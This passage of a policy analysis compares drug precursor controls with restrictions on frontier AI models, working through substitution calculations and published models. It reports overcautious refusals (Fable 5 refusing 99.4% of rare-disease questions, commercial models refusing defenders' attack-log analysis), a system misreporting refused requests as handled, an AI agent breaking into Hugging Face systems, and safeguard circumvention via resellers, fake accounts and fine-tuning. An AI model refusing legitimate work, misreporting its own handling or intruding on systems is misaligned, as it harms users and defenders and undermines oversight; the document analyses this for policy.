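The results were not combined into an average effect because the controls covered different chemicals, places and outcomes. The 38% success rate is therefore not the chance that the next control will work. It includes laws that closed small laboratories without changing the price or use of the drug.

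Both company closures worked, compared with 12 of the other 35 interventions. But two cases are very few, and if closures had the same success rate as the other interventions, both would still succeed about 12% of the time.

The reviewers rated the studies with a standard checklist and judged the overall risk of bias reasonably low. The main weakness was that in seven studies (27%) other events could easily have influenced the results. Such a checklist rates a study's design, so it can miss problems that show up only when someone compares several papers. In 2024 Giommoni compared the Cunningham team's papers and found that two dated Mexico's first controls to November 2005, when the country began limiting imports. A third used January 2005, when Mexico had only decided to tighten its rules, and that date coincided with a sudden change in the type of methamphetamine on sale. Giommoni asked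 for an explanation but did not accuse the team of manipulating data.

No study of fentanyl or any other synthetic opioid met the review's criteria, so the review does not cover the drug that has recently killed the most Americans. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and all of it concerns measures from 2010 or earlier. Nearly all the studies treat a regulation as a single action, although one law may combine record-keeping, licences, storage rules and advance notice of exports. Nobody knows which of these parts reduced supply, so an AI developer cannot use the review to decide whether to copy the customer checks, the monitoring or the reporting.

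### Why 23 controls failed

Giommoni and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor targeting. Some rules covered chemicals that drug makers were not using, such as commercial mixtures containing acetic anhydride. An AI developer can make the same mistake. After Fable 5 returned to the market, its new classifier blocked a technique whose results eight other models could reproduce in Anthropic's own test.

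Other rules, such as limits on cold medicine, affected only small producers. They closed home laboratories, but large producers did not buy from pharmacies and kept the market supplied. This finding applies less well to AI. When a small laboratory closes, its customers buy from someone else, but a person who gives up on attacking a hospital's computers usually leaves no customer for another attacker to serve. Stopping many minor misusers can therefore reduce harm even if the most capable ones continue. Hired hackers and propaganda firms are exceptions, because their clients can go to a competitor.

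The remaining failures happened because suppliers adapted, usually by getting chemicals or finished drugs from another country. AI misusers and developers have adapted in similar ways. Some banned users came back through resellers, AI laboratories collected a rival's outputs through fake accounts, and developers abroad published models that could replace the restricted ones.

### Conditions for a restriction to work

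The chemical and AI cases suggest five conditions that make a restriction more likely to reduce harm. The table gives examples of where each held and where it failed.

| Condition | Chemical controls | AI restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else does the task as well | Held while methamphetamine made from P2P was weaker; failed when makers switched to pseudoephedrine tablets in 1994 | Held for Mythos Preview's exploit writing; failed for the results in Amazon's report on Fable 5 |
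| There are few suppliers | Held for the companies closed in 1995 and 2007; failed for pharmacies | Held while only Anthropic had a model this good at exploits; fails once anyone can download one |
| The substitute is restricted too | Held for sodium permanganate in 2006; failed when imports replaced home-made methamphetamine | Held for rival closed models with strong safeguards; fails for open-weight models |
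| Replacement is slow | Cocaine stayed scarce for years after 2006; the price of methamphetamine recovered in four months in 1995 | Exploit skill like Mythos Preview's probably stayed out of open-weight models for at least five months; Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights within a week of the Fable 5 order |
| Defenders use the delay | No study measured this | Large companies repaired many flaws; volunteer projects repaired few |

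The evidence for these conditions is mixed. Giommoni and colleagues think that cocaine and heroin markets recover more slowly than the methamphetamine market because cocaine and heroin producers have fewer substitute chemicals and cannot easily move elsewhere. But cocaine recovered from the 1989 act within two years, and the cause of its longer shortage after 2006 is disputed. Methamphetamine use, meanwhile, stayed down for years after the Mexican company closed. The lack of a good substitute probably slows recovery, but the drug studies do not show by how much.

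A restriction can meet a condition for one task but not for another. For example, other models could find many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, but could not write comparable exploits. A restriction can also stop meeting a condition within months, since an ability that only one developer has in April may be available to anyone with suitable hardware by autumn.

Using the delay well depends on people outside the company that restricts its model. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects AI-assisted reports of software flaws, checks them and sends them to government and infrastructure defenders. It has begun receiving reports, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

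### Differences between chemicals and models

Drug makers use up their chemicals and have to buy more for the next batch, so a control can work even if it starts after they have relied on a chemical for years. It can also work in part, because police who intercept half the shipments leave producers with about half as much. But stopping half the downloads of an open-weight model achieves almost nothing, because anyone with a copy can easily share it with everyone else. Altered versions of a model can be shared in the same way, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

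Running a model does use up computing time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical analysis of decisions to withhold AI models, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for its open-weight model Kimi K3. A person without such hardware can download the model but hardly use it. Computing therefore resembles a bulk chemical more closely than model weights do, since heavy users need a continuing supply that a state can try to control. But chips, unlike chemicals, can be used for years, and smaller models need far fewer of them.

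A chemical company loses control of its product on delivery. The operator of a closed model handles every request and can refuse the next one, so it has tighter control than a chemical licence provides. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect successful attacks on the safeguards. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has less control than a chemical company, because the weights, unlike a chemical, are not used up.

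AI models also differ from precursors such as ephedrine in that people can improve them after release, which makes comparisons at the time of release less reliable. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if its safeguards fail, and whose users can weaken those safeguards by further training.

Chemical substitutes have a limit, because even a perfect one yields only the same drug. AI substitutes keep improving and eventually overtake the restricted model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains this with two effects of more efficient training. Under the access effect, training a model to a given level takes less computing over time, so developers with smaller budgets can eventually reach that level. Under the performance effect, the same budget buys a better model over time,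 so the biggest spenders stay ahead. When substitutes catch up with a restricted model, some defenders may therefore already have a better one. How much this helps depends on whether they can get their repairs to users, because software stays vulnerable until it is updated.

Sellers' incentives also differ between the two cases. Chemical controls add paperwork for companies and sometimes reduce their sales. Commey argues that an AI developer can profit from restricting access, because customers stay dependent on its service and keep paying. A developer may therefore restrict more than safety requires. A company may also restrict too little, publishing weights to win users or undercut a competitor while other people bear the harm from misuse.

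### What legal users pay

In both fields, restrictions burden people who have done nothing wrong, and the burden can outlast the benefit, as Blemings and Cunningham argue about cold medicine. Ordinary AI users can often switch models as easily as misusers can, so restricting one model may burden them less than a rule covering every brand of cold tablet burdens people with colds. This depends largely on whether the other model allows their work.

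Doctors and medical researchers who rely on the restricted model can lose a great deal. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) tested four models on questions that included 1,122 about diagnosing rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of these, while Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 refused none and put the right diagnosis first in 21% to 28% of cases. Anthropic had said Opus 4.8 would handle blocked requests, but in all 1,945 refusals across the study's tests, the system reported that Fable 5 had handled the request. Users who wanted an answer had to choose another model themselves.

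Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later found that the main cause was one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The Hugging Face team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This was a single case, and Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, but the incident shows that limiting open-weight models would take a useful tool from defenders as well as attackers.

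The 2026 suspension seems to have done little harm to many programmers' work. On a standard programming test, Fable 5 solved 80.0% of the problems and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing people who lost Fable 5 and later regained it with people who used Opus 4.8 throughout. In that comparison, Fable 5's higher score did not lead to more work getting done. The result covers only Anthropic's programming tool, and the measured effect includes any change in speed or usage limits.

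If an 11-point gap on a test made no difference to programmers' output, a gap on a hacking test may also overstate how much a misuser loses by switching models. But the gap in exploit writing between Mythos Preview and the open-weight models was far larger.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose, with invented numbers, 100 people try to misuse AI for the same purpose in one year. If all of them had the restricted model, 20 would succeed. If all had the best substitute, 14 would succeed. If they had neither, 10 would still succeed by other means.

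Now suppose that a restriction takes the model away from everyone, and that 70 people switch to the substitute while 30 do not. The expected number of successes is then 12.8 (70 × 0.14 + 30 × 0.10), so the restriction prevents 7.2. A general formula makes it easier to change the assumptions:

successes prevented = (M − N) − s × (S − N)

M is the number who would succeed if all 100 had the restricted model, S is the number if all had the substitute, N is the number if they had neither, and s is the share who switch. In the example, M − N is 10, S − N is 4 and s is 0.7, which again gives 7.2.

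If the substitute is as good as the restricted model, the restriction prevents only 3 successes, all among the 30 people who do not switch. If the substitute is worse at first but catches up after six months, the restriction prevents 5.1, the average of 7.2 and 3. The table shows results for different numbers of people switching.

| People who switch | Substitute stays worse | Substitute catches up after six months | Substitute is equal from the start |
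|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 70 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

The number of misusers who switch to another model matters much more when that model is a good substitute. If the number rises from 50 to 90 in every 100, the benefit of the restriction falls by only a fifth when the substitute stays worse, but by four fifths when it is equal from the start. To predict a restriction's effect, a developer therefore needs to know how many misusers would look for another model, as well as how capable the substitute is. Companies' reports on banned accounts do not show how many would look.

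The example assumes that people switch to the substitute at once. If they switch at a steady rate and 70 have switched by the end of the year, the average number using the substitute during the year is about 42. The restriction then prevents 8.3 successes if the substitute is weaker and 5.8 if it is equal.

**Safeguards.** The example also assumes that without the restriction, every misuser would get the model's full help. Suppose the developer would instead have sold it with safeguards that only one misuser in ten could get past. The other nine would be no better off than under the restriction, so withholding the model would prevent 0.72 successes instead of 7.2. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that its safeguards had reduced Fable's risks to about those of models already on sale. The argument depends on the share of misusers who can get past the safeguards, and nobody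 has published that figure for the most harmful tasks.

If ten of the 100 people still get the restricted model through stolen keys or resellers, the restriction affects only 90, and its benefit falls from 7.2 to about 6.5. A small amount of diversion reduces the benefit much less than a good substitute does. But if one of the ten steals the weights and publishes them, the restriction ends for everyone.

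Suppose the substitute catches up after six months, but defenders have used that time to make repairs that leave attempts with any tool a quarter less likely to succeed. Expected successes in the second half of the year then fall from 8.5 to about 6.4, and the total prevented rises from 5.1 to 7.2. A well-used six-month delay can prevent as many successes as keeping the substitute inferior for the whole year. This assumes that defenders would not have made the same repairs without the delay.

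### Comparing the example with methamphetamine

In their methamphetamine study, Freylejer and Orr estimated that imports from Mexico offset 62% to 83% of the effect that American precursor laws would otherwise have had on price, so 17% to 38% of the effect remained. The equivalent in the example, whose numbers are invented, is the number of successes prevented as a share of the ten that the restriction would prevent if nobody switched. That share is 72% with the weaker substitute, 51% if the substitute catches up after six months, and 30% if it is equal from the start.

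Only the case with an equal substitute falls within the methamphetamine range of 17% to 38%. This makes sense because Mexican methamphetamine was a finished drug at least as good as the home-made kind. For the example to match that range, 62 to 83 of the 100 people would have to switch to the equal substitute.

The comparison has limits. Freylejer and Orr measured price, and a higher price is only a step towards less drug use. Substitutes also affect the whole drug market, because cheap imports limit what every dealer can charge, including dealers who never import. AI misusers each have to find a substitute and learn to use it, so a restriction could keep more of its effect than it would in a drug market, unless someone packages the substitute and sells it to the others.

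### Published models that challenge the method

The example treats all 100 misusers alike. Commey's model separates skilled and well-funded attackers, who can look for substitutes, from opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get. It also includes defenders, who may need the restricted model themselves. In the model, an attacker or defender who lacks the restricted model finds an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant average rate λ per year. If the restricted model would add an amount of ability q, the amount that releasing it would still add after t years is

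q × e<sup>−λt</sup>

The exponential part is the chance that the person has not yet found a substitute. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute and defenders about 17. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one, so releasing the model then would help defenders more if it is equally useful to both.

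This is an important objection to withholding a model, but one of its assumptions is doubtful. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, and acknowledges that this leaves out events that affect everyone at once. Publishing a strong open-weight model is such an event, because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Skilled attackers get ahead mainly through channels that defenders will not use, such as theft and false accounts. So far, the only known intruders to reach a Mythos model used leaked information.

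Commey also calculates the chance that defenders with early access put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. With μ as the defenders' rate of deployment and τ as the length of their head start in years, the chance is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

With Commey's illustrative values, where defenders take about five months on average and attackers 13, a six-month head start succeeds about 60% of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would not do much better. For open-source projects that repair reported flaws slowly, paying people to do the repairs may therefore matter more than the length of the restriction.

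Commey then compared four policies: keeping the model under lasting control, giving defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumed values, immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44% of cases, a head start in 31%, lasting control in 18%, and publication with few restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the values, so they are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for lasting control to 32%, and narrowing them reduced it to 8%.

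In those results, lasting control was best in 13% of cases when skilled attackers found substitutes quickly and in 25% when they found them slowly. It was best in 38% of cases when opportunistic misuse was severe and in 3% when that misuse was minor. In this model, a restriction is most valuable for stopping people who will not look for a substitute, like the 30 in the example.

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders each need to get a substitute, how long it takes to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers act only because a model is easy to get. Until researchers measure them, neither Commey's model nor the simpler calculation can predict the effect of a particular restriction.

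Both models also assume that a person who switches does no more harm than before. But when a harder-to-abuse version of the prescription painkiller OxyContin replaced the original in 2010, some users switched to heroin, a more dangerous drug. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) found that heroin deaths rose most in the states where people had misused OxyContin most, and concluded that the change had largely caused the heroin epidemic that followed. They found less evidence that overall opioid deaths fell in those states.

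Giommoni and colleagues found no sign of this after precursor controls, perhaps because those controls made drugs scarcer without sending individual users to look for another product. AI restrictions act directly on the person who wants to use the model, so in this respect they are closer to the OxyContin case. In the calculation, the restriction would increase misuse if more than 24 of every 100 people succeeded with the substitute. A weaker model could increase misuse if it ran on the attacker's own machine, where no company could notice someone preparing an attack.
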